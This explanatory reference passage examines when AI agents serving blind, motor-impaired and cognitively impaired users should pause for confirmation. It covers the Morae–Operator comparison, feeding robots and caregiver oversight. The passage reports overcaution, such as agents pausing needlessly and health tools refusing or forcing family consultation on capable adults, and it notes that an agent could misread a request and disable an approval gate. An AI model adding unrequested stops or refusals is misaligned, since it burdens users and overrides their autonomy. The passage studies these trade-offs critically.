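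Developers can test whether agents stop where they should. *Navigation Alone Is Not Enough* (Patapati, 2026) presents 225 web tasks for agents that assist blind and low-vision people. In 43 of them, the agent should stop and ask before an important final step, such as sending a payment. The agent must also explain each step in words that make sense to someone who can't see the screen. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded on 44% of the tasks it was given, but it could fail a task for any reason, including getting lost on the page, and not only for missing a stop. The stopping points are fixed for each task, so the benchmark can't show whether an agent adapts to the person it is helping.

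### Does costly checking call for a different policy?

In *Assistive Agents Need Accessibility Alignment*, Hu, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue that blind and visually impaired people need agents that behave differently, as well as screens and prompts they can read. They write that general-purpose agents are built on the assumptions that users can easily check results, usually by looking, and that mistakes are easy to see and correct. Neither assumption holds for a blind person who asks an agent to read a medicine label, because they can't easily check the dose and can't safely test it by taking it.

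An agent built on those assumptions may fail to stop when it should, such as by booking a ride to an address that nobody has verified, or it may stop needlessly to pester the user with questions about low-risk tasks. Hu and colleagues call both errors "miscalibrated autonomy". They propose that an agent's freedom to act should depend on the risk, the agent's confidence and the user's situation. When it is unsure, the agent should ask for more information, suggest a safer alternative, pause or decline. With the medicine label, it would request another photo or refer the user to a pharmacist.

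The simple model in this reference supports only part of the argument. If mistakes do more harm to a blind user, L is higher and the gate should ask more often. But harder checking lowers q and raises c, and both are reasons to ask less often. So the right policy for a blind user may differ without including more prompts. Where L is high and q is close to zero, the prompt itself needs fixing, as with the missing ingredients. Declining instead has a drawback, because the person with the medicine bottle still needs to know the dose.

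L is also not higher for every action. Hu and colleagues draw much of their support from navigation, where a wrong instruction can send someone into traffic. A wrong $5 grocery item costs a blind shopper about as much as it costs anyone else, though discovering and returning it takes some extra effort.

Hu and colleagues rely mainly on a review of 417 publications from 2012 to 2025, from which they extracted 778 examples of tasks that blind and visually impaired people need help with. About a third concerned getting around safely, and another third concerned reading. Only 100 were about reading and using digital interfaces, the category closest to what computer-use agents do. These counts reflect what researchers have worked on. Because the review did not compare any gates, it cannot show how often agents stop at the wrong moment or whether a different policy would reduce harm. Hu and colleagues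 acknowledge that their framework still needs testing in long-term use.

Hu and colleagues also claim that neither larger models nor later changes to the interface can solve the problem alone. That is too strong if it means that such changes do little. If better models cut p by 90%, the expected loss falls by 90% even for someone who can check nothing, though that person would still be worse protected than a user who can check. Claude Code's screen reader mode, a later change to the interface, removed a real obstacle to answering without altering the rules on when Claude asks. But it could not supply information that a prompt left out, and Hu and colleagues are right about that limit.

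### When users blame themselves

A user who finds a mistake may not realize that the AI made it. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (Sakib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with six blind or low-vision people in the United States about AI tools, including apps that describe photos. When a description was wrong, participants often blamed their own lighting or camera angle. One said "garbage in, garbage out". That explanation is sometimes right, but a person who can't see the photo can't easily tell whether the photo or the AI caused the error.

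Participants in studies of other tools were also unsure whether a mistake was theirs or the tool's. A participant in *Finding the Signal in the Noise* went through an AI's instructions two or three times while trying to change a screen reader setting, thinking they had missed a step, before concluding that the instructions were wrong. *Say It My Way* (2026) studied blind people asking an AI about what their camera showed. One participant described having to work out whether the app had misled her or she had done something wrong.

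The software professionals in *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* were quick to blame the AI rather than themselves, although some felt that they were among the people least able to tell when it was making things up. Sakib and colleagues had no sighted comparison group, so their interviews can't show that blind people blame themselves more than sighted people do. None of these findings comes from a study of approval prompts.

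If self-blame does carry over to agents, it would distort what companies learn from approvals. Suppose an agent orders the wrong granola and the shopper assumes the request was unclear. The shopper words the next request more carefully and approves the next prompt as readily as before. The company receives no complaint, and a gate that learns from past answers counts two approvals from a satisfied customer. Its estimate of p for this person would then be too low, and it would let more actions through. Sakib and colleagues recommend that agents tell users at each step whether a problem came from unclear input or from the agent, and get explicit confirmation before irreversible actions.

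Blind users already have ways to catch errors when the stakes are high. One of Sakib's participants scans a product's barcode and compares the result with the AI's description. Another takes three or four photos from different angles, and a third calls a human volunteer when the AI is "acting weird" about money or a document. Participants in *Say It My Way* preferred to ask a sighted person or compare several AI tools for medication labels and medical reports. But blind people in *Misfitting With AI* (2024) sometimes got conflicting answers from two apps and were left uncertain. *More Than Just Access* (2026) found that checking was easiest for people who already knew something about the subject.

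All of these checks take time, and most need something to compare with the AI's account. Once an agent has sent the message or paid, it is too late to call a volunteer. A gate can give the user time to check first, as long as the prompt does not expire while they are on the phone. It can also show the store's own ingredients list and the product's barcode number, which the shopper can look up elsewhere, whereas a summary such as "similar granola, same price" only repeats the agent's account.

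## Morae: an agent that pauses when the user has a choice to make

The gates described so far stop an agent before an action that could do damage. Morae, a research agent for blind and low-vision people, instead stops when several options fit the request and the user hasn't said which they want. It is the most direct test so far of a different stopping rule for disabled users. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) based the rule on what happened when four people used an ordinary agent for a week.

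### A week with an agent that didn't ask

Two of the four people were totally blind and two were legally blind, and none had used such an agent before. They installed a version of TaxyAI, an open-source browser agent, that recorded every step. Over the week they made 638 different requests. Of these, 576 were workable tasks, on 40 platforms including shops, calendars and email. The rest were greetings, questions about a website's features, or requests for things the website couldn't do.

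The agent reported finishing 484 of these tasks. Two annotators reviewed the screenshots and logs to see what it had actually done.

| What happened in the 484 tasks | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The agent did what the user asked, and only one option fitted | 189 |
| The agent made a plain error, such as not sorting by price | 113 |
| The user left something out, and the agent kept a default or left the field empty | 107 |
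| Several options fitted, and the agent picked one | 75 |

A user might ask for a flight between two cities without giving a date, or for the "best chocolate" without saying what would make it best. In Peng and colleagues' main example, a participant wanted the cheapest sweetened sparkling water on Target's website. Three flavors shared the lowest price, and the agent put one in the cart without mentioning the others.

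The annotators counted all 182 tasks in the last two rows as wrong. That may be too harsh, since some people don't care which flavor they get. If every user had been content with the agent's choice, its success rate would have been 77% instead of 39%. Peng and colleagues don't report how much participants minded the agent's choices.

Participants rarely knew there had been a choice, so they could hardly have complained. In interviews, the researchers went through six tasks with each of the four participants, three of which involved an unstated preference. In 95% of those three-per-person tasks, participants had not realized that other options existed. No whole number of tasks out of 12 gives 95%, so the figure is best read as "nearly always". One participant said that without the interview, "I wouldn't know there were several choices at the same price." The exceptions were mostly cases where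 people had forgotten a detail, such as the time of a meeting, and noticed that the agent had used a default.

Participants still liked the agent. They completed 40% of the interview tasks with it, taking 42 seconds per task, compared with 25% and 217 seconds with a screen reader alone. Working without the agent would have given them back control over the flavor, but at too great a loss of speed and completed tasks.

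### Pausing for danger and pausing for preference

The agent in the field study already had an approval gate, a safety prompt that required confirmation before the final step of any task with outside effects, such as a purchase or a deletion. OpenAI's Operator had the same rule, as Willison shows in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*. Operator's prompt continues, "Do not confirm before adding items to a cart, or other intermediate steps." But the agent chooses the flavor when it adds an item to the cart, so the safety rule worked as intended and still let the agent make a choice that could matter to the user without asking.

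A later confirmation at checkout wouldn't necessarily help. It would show the shopper which water was in the cart, but probably not which others were available. Without knowing the alternatives, the shopper would have no reason to object and would approve the purchase.

Morae's rule for pausing depends mainly on the chance of error, p, whereas a rule aimed at danger depends mainly on the possible loss, L. Suppose a shopper wants a can of water that comes in three flavors at the same price, and likes only one of them. An arbitrary pick is wrong two times in three. If the wrong flavor bothers the shopper as much as losing a dollar, and the shopper always picks the right one when asked, then asking saves the equivalent of 67 cents on average, which is worth more than the effort of a quick answer. A gate based only on L would never have the agent ask, because the possible loss is so small.

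The preference rule can also miss risks. If a store offers only one replacement for the granola, the agent has no options to choose between and may accept it without asking, even for the shopper with the allergy.

### How Morae decides

Before each action, Morae gives the model GPT-4o the user's request, a screenshot, a simplified version of the page's code, and a record of what the agent has done so far. For the sparkling water, the procedure would run like this:

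1. Morae carries out the critical actions first. These apply a preference that the user did state, or bring up information needed to compare the options. Here it searches for sweetened sparkling water and sorts the results by price. If it paused before sorting, it would have to ask about a whole page of drinks.
2. The model writes itself questions about possible ambiguity and answers them. Do several products share the lowest price? Has the website filled in a default? Each answer is yes, no, "unanswerable" or "not important", and a single yes counts as an ambiguity. Three flavors tie, so the answer to the first question is yes.
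3. The model checks whether the agent has gathered enough detail for the user to choose. If it has recorded the prices but not the flavors and ratings, it goes back for them.
4. With an ambiguity and enough detail, Morae pauses. If only one drink had the lowest price, it would go straight on and add that drink to the cart.

When Morae pauses, it plays a distinctive tone to alert the user. It also builds a small form, with headings that a screen reader can follow, where the user can check the details and answer. The shopper might get three radio buttons, each with a flavor and a rating. For a flight, the form would also list the defaults that apply if the user leaves a field unchanged.

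None of these four steps depends on who the user is. The model's "not important" label is a guess about what would matter to people in general. Morae's policy is therefore the same for every user, and it is built around the needs of one group.

### The test against Operator

Peng and colleagues tested the rule on 256 tasks from the field study, half of which involved a choice. They had designed the rule using the remaining 54 tasks with a choice. Each agent did every task three times. It had to pause at exactly the step the annotators had marked if the task involved a choice, and finish without pausing if it didn't.

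Morae succeeded on 65.6% of the tasks that needed a pause, compared with 50.8% for Operator. On tasks that needed no pause, Operator succeeded more often than Morae (55.5% versus 44.8%).

Peng and colleagues also measured how accurately the agents paused. An agent that paused at every opportunity would catch more of the choices but waste much of the user's time. Precision, the share of an agent's pauses that were correct, was 59.7% for Morae and 58.7% for Operator. Recall, the share of needed pauses that the agent made, was 69.8% for Morae and 59.1% for Operator.

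Morae found more of the choices without losing precision, but it also paused more often overall, and precision alone doesn't show how many extra interruptions that meant. The approximate counts below are worked back from the published rates, assuming that a pause made too early was scored as a wrong pause and not also as a missed one.

| | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|
| **128 tasks with a choice** | | |
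| Paused at the right step | 65 | 84 |
| Paused too early | 18 | 8 |
| Missed the right step | 45 | 36 |
| **128 tasks without a choice** | | |
| Finished without pausing | 71 | 57 |
| Paused needlessly | 28 | 49 |
| Failed in some other way | 29 | 22 |

Morae paused 30 more times than Operator, and 19 more of its pauses came at the right moment. If mistimed pauses save the user nothing, a well-timed one has to save about 1.6 times the cost of answering a pause for the extra pauses to be worthwhile. By the previous section's estimate, a short prompt takes a blind user roughly 37 seconds, worth 21 cents, so a well-timed pause would need to save about 33 cents. A pause in the sparkling water example would save at least that much, but less than the $2.37 needed for someone whose answers cost $1.50 each.

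The result also depends on how often people's requests leave a choice open. Over all 256 tasks, Morae succeeded 55.2% of the time and Operator 53.1%. Morae has the higher success rate only if more than about 42% of tasks involve a choice. In the field study, at least 32% did. The share may have been higher, because the annotators didn't look for choices in tasks that had failed for other reasons. A user who gives very precise instructions could be better off with Operator's behavior.

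Simpler versions of Morae did much worse. When the researchers told the agent only to pause if preferences seemed unclear, it made only 18.6% of the needed pauses. Having the agent ask itself questions at every step, without the planning that puts critical actions first, raised recall to 57.9% but lowered precision to 32.6%. That version often asked the user before it had done enough of the task to know what the options were.

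Operator was much better at pausing before risky actions. In its launch system card, OpenAI reported that Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the time when it needed to, on 607 tasks in 20 risky categories. After a newer model replaced the original in May, OpenAI (2025) reported 94%, and 100% for financial transactions. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 59.1% in Peng and colleagues' test, which used other tasks and counted only pauses at the exact step. Still, one would expect such a gap, because OpenAI trained Operator to confirm risky actions and told it not to ask about intermediate steps.

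### Ten people try three agents

Ten other blind and low-vision people then compared Morae, Operator and TaxyAI in two-hour remote sessions. They used each agent on Target, Google Calendar and Google Docs, in varying order. The tasks included adding the highest-rated beer to the cart, creating a calendar event, and inserting page numbers.

| Average per participant | TaxyAI | Operator | Morae |
|---|---|---|---|
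| Choices that matched the user's preferences | 1.92 | 2.98 | 4.03 |
| Tasks completed | 2.60 | 3.90 | 5.50 |
| Time spent on a task | 56 s | 87 s | 129 s |
| Usefulness, rated out of 7 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 6.5 |

The paper is unclear about how many tasks each person attempted with each agent. It describes nine tasks across three applications "using all 3 agents". Most likely each person did all nine with every agent, because the other possible reading, three tasks per agent, is inconsistent with the 5.5 tasks completed per person with Morae. On that assumption, the completion rates were 61% for Morae, 43% for Operator and 29% for TaxyAI.

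On that reading, Morae's extra time looks like less of a drawback. If the times are averages over all nine tasks, participants spent about 212 seconds per completed task with Morae, counting failed attempts, compared with 200 with Operator and 193 with TaxyAI. Participants waited longer and answered more questions with Morae, but spent far less of their time on tasks that failed.

The study also found that people wanted different things. With TaxyAI, participants nearly always ended up with the same options because the agent chose for them. Their results varied more with Operator and most with Morae, so a better guess at the average shopper's preferences would not have satisfied everyone.

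All ten participants preferred Morae, but its pausing rule may be only part of the reason. Morae also played sounds as it worked, confirmed when it had finished, and offered to have a second model check the result. Operator ran in a remote browser that it showed as a stream of pictures, so participants couldn't use their screen readers to verify what it had done. On sensitive sites such as email, Operator paused if the user became inactive or left the page, to make sure somebody was supervising. That safeguard does little for a person who is present but can't see the pictures. An accessible version of Operator might have done better against Morae, even with its stopping rule unchanged.

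Every participant was blind or had low vision, so the study can't show whether they gain more from these pauses than sighted people do. A sighted shopper who watches the agent would probably see all three flavors, but one who leaves it running in another window would miss them too. Peng and colleagues write that people with cognitive disabilities may need simpler text and people with motor impairments may need customizable controls, but they tested neither.

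The agents have also changed. According to a July 2025 notice on OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), Operator became part of ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI has since retired. Morae ran on GPT-4o, and newer models may need fewer pauses to find the same choices. *Ask Less, Ask Better* tested eight models on customer-service tasks with simulated users. Limiting the models to one to three questions per task cut the estimated burden on the user by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the task reward. For the same burden, GPT-6 Astra and Grok 4.6 gained more than twice as much from their questions as any of the other six models. The limit didn't apply to confirmations that company policy required, so these results mostly concern the kind of questions Morae asks.

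Even a better model lacks the information to pick the flavor someone likes if they have never said. Capable models also don't always follow a choice the user has made. In the three-week study of the OLLA agent, Kodandaram and colleagues found that GPT-5 sometimes picked a common default, such as "Normal" margins, when the user had asked for custom ones. This contributed to 68 of its 597 unsuccessful attempts.

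### A threshold for each user

One of the ten participants, a totally blind graduate student, was comfortable letting the agent continue on its own. She thought other blind people might want more pauses and suggested a setting for this. Another wanted Morae to show its confidence in its suggestions so he could decide when to explore the page himself. Even among people with the same impairment and the same screen reader skills, a single threshold for pausing would be too low for some and too high for others.

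Peng and colleagues propose, but have not built, a version of Morae that scores how necessary a pause is instead of making a yes-or-no decision. The score would reflect the uncertainty on the page and how sensitive the user is to a wrong choice. Morae would pause when the score passed a threshold learned from the person's past use, and the threshold would be lower for a payment than for scrolling.

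Like any gate that learns from past answers, this one could gradually stop asking users to choose, even when it should ask. Users may complain about a needless pause, but a missed pause usually goes unrecorded because they don't know that a choice existed.

The closest attempt so far, *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues, 2026), illustrates the problem. The team, which included Morae co-author Jeffrey Bigham, recorded 20 people doing 20 web tasks each with an agent they could interrupt. The researchers sorted participants into four groups by how often they intervened and whether they gave control back, then trained models to predict the next intervention. The best model was right on 85.3% of steps, but so was a rule that never predicted an intervention, because people intervened on only about one step in seven. Unlike that rule, the model did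 correctly predict some interventions.

Sixteen people then tried an agent that prompted them only when a model predicted they would step in. Their ratings averaged 36.8% higher than the earlier agent's. Guo and colleagues don't report whether any participants were disabled.

The researchers didn't train a separate model for the "hands-off" group because its members never intervened, which left no interventions to learn from. A blind shopper who doesn't know about the other flavors would look just like a member of that group.

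Asking people directly seems more promising. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen et al., 2026) tested whether agents could learn 14 preferences about how to work with someone, including when to act without asking. Four simulated users, modeled on sitcom characters, reacted to the agents over 99 sessions. Agents with no memory chose the right setting 49.6% of the time, barely above the 45.2% expected from guessing. Three of the four memory systems did no better, and the best reached 59.2%. When the researchers told the agents the preference, every model chose correctly at least 96% of the time for every user. Real people may be less consistent than these simulations, but the setting the graduate student suggested looks easier to get right than a threshold inferred from behavior.

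Even with a setting for how often the agent pauses, people who choose fewer pauses won't know which choices they miss. While the item is still in the cart, the agent could tell them, "I chose lime. Berry and orange cost the same." The user could easily ignore the message, and any correction would be evidence that the agent should have paused. None of these studies tested such a message.

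## Users with motor impairments: what each confirmation costs

A person who can see the whole screen but can't use a mouse or keyboard may understand an approval prompt at a glance and still need half a minute to answer it. That raises c, the cost of answering, which is a reason for fewer prompts. But the input methods these users rely on produce accidental selections and misheard commands, so a confirmation can catch mistakes that other users rarely make.

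The best evidence on this conflict comes from studies of robots that feed people. None of these studies tested an agent that operates software, so they apply to approval gates only by analogy.

### Answering without a mouse or keyboard

In switch scanning, the computer highlights the options on the screen one at a time, and the user presses a switch when the one they want is highlighted. The switch may be a button beside the head or a tube that the user sips or puffs on. Eye-gaze systems estimate where the user is looking and select a button after the user has looked at it for a set period, called the dwell time. In head pointing, a camera tracks the user's head, or a reflective dot on their nose, and the pointer moves to match. The user clicks by holding still or pressing a switch. With voice control, the user speaks commands such as "click approve".

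Scanning time depends on the screen layout as well as the user. Let n be the number of options in the cycle, k the position of the one the user wants, s the seconds per step, and m the chance that the user misses that option each time it lights up. Each miss adds a full cycle, and the average number of misses is m ÷ (1 − m). An answer therefore takes about s × (k + n × m ÷ (1 − m)) seconds.

Suppose the cycle includes the page around the prompt, so it has eight options, and "Approve" is the fifth. The numbers in the table are invented and leave out reading time.

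| User and prompt | Per prompt | 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 seconds per step, misses 1 time in 10 | 8.8 s | 2 min 57 s |
| 3 seconds per step, misses 1 time in 4 | 23 s | 7 min 40 s |
| Same slower user, who first opens the details (fourth option) | 43 s | 14 min 20 s |
| Same slower user, scanning only the prompt's three options, with "Approve" second | 9 s | 3 min |

Someone who takes two seconds to click with a mouse would spend 40 seconds on all 20 prompts. For the slower switch user, restricting the scan to the prompt saves more time than halving the number of prompts. Opening the details nearly doubles the time, so this user has a strong reason to approve without checking.

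At $20 an hour, 43 seconds is worth about 24 cents, so strain or waiting would have to account for most of the $1.50 assumed earlier. If the 20 prompts arrive unpredictably over an hour, the user has to stay within reach of the switch throughout.

Bite times with a feeding robot also differed widely between input methods. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues had six people with motor impairments eat a meal in a cafeteria, office or conference room, controlling the robot through a web app. The median bite took 60 to 75 seconds for the four who used touch or a stylus, and 101 seconds for a man who used a mouth joystick. A man who used voice control took 146 seconds, though with a slower version of the robot. People can't use a mouth joystick or voice control while they are chewing or talking. These times include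 the robot's movements, so they don't show how long a single selection takes.

### When the input makes the mistake

People use their eyes to read as well as to select, so an eye-gaze system that responds to every look will press buttons the user only meant to read. This is known as the Midas touch problem. Requiring users to hold their gaze on a button for a set period, called the dwell time, reduces the problem but makes every selection slower. Suppose users who are only reading an "Approve" button look at it for 0.6 seconds on average, and the lengths of these glances follow an exponential distribution. A dwell time of half a second would turn 43% of those glances into approvals, compared with 19% at one second and 4% at two. Over 20 prompts, the two-second setting would require 30 more seconds of staring than the half-second setting.

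Accidental selection by gaze is especially awkward for approval prompts, because the user's eyes both read the prompt and answer it. A designer could keep the details away from the buttons, or require a longer gaze to approve than to refuse.

*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a feeding robot with a similar problem. By default, it brings food closer when the user opens their mouth. One user expected ordinary conversation to trigger this, so he created a gesture that required holding his mouth open for longer.

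With scanning, a user who presses late selects the next option by mistake. If that happens on 2% of prompts, the chance of at least one wrong answer in 20 prompts is about 33%. Each additional prompt therefore increases the chance of approving something by accident.

A confirmation can also catch an error in the original request. Suppose a voice system mishears one command in 20. An agent that acts immediately will start one task in 20 wrongly. If it first reads the request back, and the system mishears the user's answer equally often, only one task in 400 goes ahead by mistake. This assumes that the two errors are independent, but a noisy room or a badly aligned eye tracker could cause both.

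A second input of the same kind may not prevent an error. Jenamani and colleagues' robot treated a nod as the signal that someone had finished drinking. When one user leaned forward to sip, the robot registered the movement as a nod and pulled away too soon. Asking for another nod could have led to the same error, but a button solved the problem. An agent could likewise accept routine answers by gaze and require a switch press for a large payment.

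Some slips need no confirmation prompt if the user can easily correct them. Nanavati and colleagues report that participants fixed problems such as mistaken clicks themselves, using an app that let them pause the robot, go back or redirect it.

### How much should a feeding robot ask?

In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) tested how much people wanted a feeding robot to decide. Ten people with mobility impairments, aged 28 to 57, ate pieces of fruit from a robotic arm in the lab. The researchers classed six as having higher mobility limitations and four as having lower ones.

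In the low-autonomy version, the user chose which piece of fruit to eat, how the fork should pick it up, what angle it should approach the mouth from, and when it should approach. Each of three other versions automated one of the last three decisions. Participants also tried each automated version with a planted error, from which the robot recovered after one attempt.

Participants said the low-autonomy version took more effort than a fully automatic one they had used earlier, but automating a single decision didn't noticeably help. Their ratings showed no statistically significant preference between the versions. They tended to feel more in control with low autonomy than with an automated version that made mistakes. Eight more people, who watched videos of an actor using the robot, showed a similar tendency. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

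People with higher mobility limitations gave significantly higher ratings on the questions about autonomy. The gap between the groups didn't vary significantly from one version to another, so the higher ratings don't show that they wanted the robot to ask less. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people with lower limitations expected more from the robot. One man with a high spinal cord injury wanted to give a single command and let the robot decide everything except its speed, while another participant preferred automation until something went wrong and then wanted the robot to ask him how to proceed.

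Participants' tolerance for errors depended on the step. On average, they would accept the robot failing to pick up food about 30% of the time and making an error while bringing it to the mouth about 25% of the time. Nobody noticed when the robot started its approach five seconds late. A gate that treated all three errors alike would prompt users about timing too often.

The best way to answer also depended on the setting. Participants preferred voice control when eating alone, but generally rated the web app higher when eating with a caregiver. One said the voice system interrupted the conversation. The burden of a confirmation, c, can therefore change for the same person depending on whether they are eating alone or with someone.

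Even a robot that asks several questions can save a user a lot of effort. One participant, who had his own robotic arm, estimated that manually steering it to bring one piece of fruit to his mouth would take about 45 minutes, while trials in the study averaged a minute and a half.

### Letting users set the stops

Two feeding systems presented in 2025 let people choose when the robot waits for them. Nanavati and colleagues' robot stops by default after it picks up food, before it approaches the mouth, and before it moves away. The user can set it to continue automatically at any of these points once its camera detects food on the fork, a face at the expected distance, or an empty fork.

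One of the researchers' collaborators, a man with quadriplegia, used the robot at home for ten meals over five days. In some lighting, it located his face so unreliably that he didn't want it to approach by itself. He steered the arm to his mouth instead, which took many movements. He then found a resting position from which a single button press would bring the fork to him. He still controlled the riskiest step, but with much less effort.

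Users of Jenamani and colleagues' robot can ask it in ordinary language to turn confirmations on or off, or to change how long it waits before continuing. A language model translates each request into changes to the settings, and a separate check rejects any value outside a fixed safe range. Two users, both co-authors, each ate three meals with it at home. One told the robot to stop showing "continue" pages. The other set a countdown to 100 seconds during a meal with company but still felt hurried, saying, "I kept watching the countdown while trying to keep up with the conversation."

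By default, the feeding robot picks up food if the user does nothing for ten seconds, which is usually harmless. But before the food reaches the user's mouth, the robot asks whether they are ready and waits for them to open their mouth. If an agent went ahead with payments after the same ten-second countdown, the slower switch user in the table would usually run out of time to refuse. Accessibility standards restrict time limits partly because of problems like this.

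Changing settings through natural language also introduced a new kind of error. One user asked to end each sip by pressing a button, and the model applied the change to the fork and the mouth wiper as well. The robot reported what it had done, but the user needed several more requests to correct it. If an agent similarly misunderstood a request to change its permissions, it could turn off an approval gate that the user wanted to keep.

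*WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) describes a feeding arm that times bites without asking the user. Sensors on a pair of glasses and around the neck send data to a model that predicts how many seconds remain until the wearer wants another bite. The arm advances if the prediction is at or below a threshold the user has chosen. A prediction of seven seconds stops the arm for someone with a threshold of six but not for someone with a threshold of eight. Applying the threshold takes almost no effort. But the model was trained on data from 14 people without motor impairments, and only two of the 17 people in the later tests had them, so it may work less well for someone who chews, speaks or moves their head differently.

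Changing settings also takes effort. Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026) warn in *Responsible Personalisation* that customization can disadvantage people who lack the time, expertise or confidence for it. If the slower switch user needs five minutes to change a permission, avoiding about 13 needless prompts at 23 seconds each makes up for that time. One task in the worked example involves more needless prompts than that, but the change only helps if the user can find the setting.

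People may also feel more in control with a standing rule than with other automation. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, participants largely kept their sense of control over an autonomous household robot if the user had programmed it. They wanted more direct control for risky jobs, such as making a snack for a child with allergies. According to *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), building a feeding robot that both suits social meals and adapts to each user is an open challenge.

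### A robot that weighs the cost of asking

Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues (2024), in *To Ask or Not To Ask*, built a model similar to the one in this reference. Their robot estimates how much worse its preferred way of picking up food might be than the next best option. It asks the user only when this possible loss exceeds the predicted burden of a question multiplied by a weight.

To predict the burden, the researchers had 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists simulating such limitations, and 89 people without them answer a robot's questions, often while doing another task. The average burden score was 0.40 for the first two groups combined and 0.36 for the third. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was nearly 0.3. Whether someone has a mobility limitation therefore does little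 to predict how much a particular question will bother them.

In simulations, the robot scored 0.67 for picking up food when it used the burden model from people without limitations. With the model from people with limitations and the therapists, it asked less and scored 0.34. Some of the drop may reflect a poor burden model, since the smaller group provided much less data. A robot that always asked scored 0.73, and one that never asked scored 0.29. In a later test with 19 people, one of whom had a severe mobility limitation, the robot succeeded 26% more often than one that never asked and added 47% less to users' burden than one that always asked.

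In the simulations, asking less meant more failed attempts to pick up food. A prompt that takes nine seconds instead of 23 would let an agent keep asking useful questions while taking less of the user's time.

### Paternalism and mandatory stops

If confirmations take effort and people want different things, a company needs a reason to impose confirmations. Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024), in *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, define paternalism as interfering with a person's autonomy, against their will, for their own good. They call it ableist when disability is the only justification. Their example is María, who has had a stroke and wants to live independently. Her worried son offers her a robot that would send him alerts about her health. Even if she accepted the robot, it would act paternalistically whenever it alerted him without her consent.

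Ghosh and colleagues attribute the problem partly to who makes the decisions. Designers, clinicians and relatives can build their own assumptions about disabled people into a robot long before anyone uses it. The researchers propose a framework and plan a checklist for designers, but haven't tested either.

Applied to agents, their definition most clearly covers a gate that asks more questions because it has learned that the user is disabled. A gate that is mandatory for everyone isn't ableist in the same direct way, but a designer who pictured only mouse users might never notice how long the same prompts take someone who uses a switch.

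Ghosh and colleagues accept that safety can sometimes justify overriding a person's decision. The case for this is strong with robots that feed people, because the user may be unable to turn away from a fork or push it aside. Nanavati and colleagues' robot stops if it meets more than one newton of force near the face (roughly the weight of a small apple), or if half a second passes without an all-clear from its safety monitor. Jenamani and colleagues follow the principles of ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots, and give the user an emergency stop button. In both home studies, researchers were also present to intervene, so neither shows how safe these systems would be unsupervised.

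These automatic stops require no action from the user unless something goes wrong. Software agents can rarely rely on an equivalent of the force sensor, because whether a payment is wrong often depends on what the user wanted. A mandatory stop for an agent therefore usually means that the user must answer a question, which strengthens the objection about paternalism. The need to protect other people or guard against an accidental selection can still justify the question. The justification is much weaker when the user understands the risk, would bear the loss alone and has deliberately turned the question off.

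An emergency stop is easier to defend because it gives the user more control, but it has to work outside the scanning cycle. If "Stop" is the last of eight options and each step takes three seconds, the agent has at least 21 more seconds to do damage before the user can reach it.

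## Older adults with cognitive impairment: confirmation, caregivers and autonomy

An approval prompt normally goes to the person the agent is working for. Some software for older people with cognitive impairment (lasting trouble with memory, attention or reasoning) also involves a relative or doctor. This second person can protect someone who no longer understands what they are approving, but may also take over decisions the user could have made alone.

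*Balancing Safety and Autonomy* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews covering 45 people aged 60 or over with a clinical diagnosis of cognitive impairment. The impairment was mild in 22 cases, moderate in 12 and severe in 11. Thirty-one spoke for themselves, and relatives or doctors spoke for the other 14, including all 11 with severe impairment.

The participants mostly used conversational health tools, such as medical question-and-answer assistants, health apps and memory training. These tools gave advice and reminders but, unlike agents, did not act on people's behalf, so most of the findings apply to approval gates only by analogy.

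### Five kinds of protection

Meng and colleagues sorted the tools' protections into five mechanisms. One, cognitive engagement maintenance, has the user recall or reason before getting an answer. When a man couldn't find his medicine, for example, the tool asked whether he had opened a particular drawer the day before. Another, human–AI relationship regulation, limits long conversations and points users toward other people. A third, risk transparency and control, covers warnings, recording notices and permission settings, which relatives often manage. One woman who saw a warning to leave an issue to her family said, "I didn't fully understand, but I stopped anyway."

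The remaining two most resemble an approval gate. One, AI capability constraint, restricts what the AI will say or do. Some tools kept to certain topics or verified sources, and some declined high-risk requests. When a 67-year-old man with mild impairment asked whether his dizziness was serious, the tool listed several possibilities and told him to contact a doctor, which made him trust it more. An agent could similarly refuse a whole category of actions, such as bank transfers.

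Human oversight embedding brings in another person before the user acts. The mildest form is only a suggestion, as when one tool suggested that a man show its advice to his daughter, who read it and told him what to do. Other tools sent abnormal health readings straight to a caregiver. The strictest form required someone else's consent. One app required face recognition from a second person when a 60-year-old man with mild impairment tried to change the time of a reminder.

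That last case is a true approval gate, with a relative as the approver. Meng and colleagues don't say what the reminder was for. Moving a reminder about a television program is harmless, but moving one about heart medication might not be. An app that requires a relative's face for both stops the user needlessly when the reminder is about television.

### Support for some users, a barrier for others

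Nearly all the participants with mild impairment, and many with moderate impairment, described conflicts between safety and autonomy. The man who had trusted the cautious answer about his dizziness objected when a tool told him to consult his family about things he could decide himself. "I am an adult, and I should have my own dignity," he said. Another man sometimes wanted only a general answer to a health question, but the tool always referred him to a doctor.

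Repeated questions also wore people out. The man who had needed a second person's face said a tool kept leading him through steps when he was already tired, until he no longer wanted to use it. He felt treated "like someone who is about to die and needs constant care". A woman with mild impairment said the protections had turned tasks she could do alone into long procedures involving other people. In this reference's model, the extra steps raised c, the burden of answering, but didn't always raise q, the chance of catching an error, because some people completed them without understanding any better.

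Caregivers of people with severe impairment mostly valued the same protections. They thought that cautious tools spread less misinformation, and that oversight made somebody clearly responsible for the decision. Meng and colleagues conclude that protections which help people with severe impairment can restrict those with mild impairment. The evidence that protections restrict people is stronger than the evidence that they help, because it comes from those who experienced the restriction rather than from caregivers. The study also did not measure whether any protection prevented harm.

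### Why fewer complaints don't show a better fit

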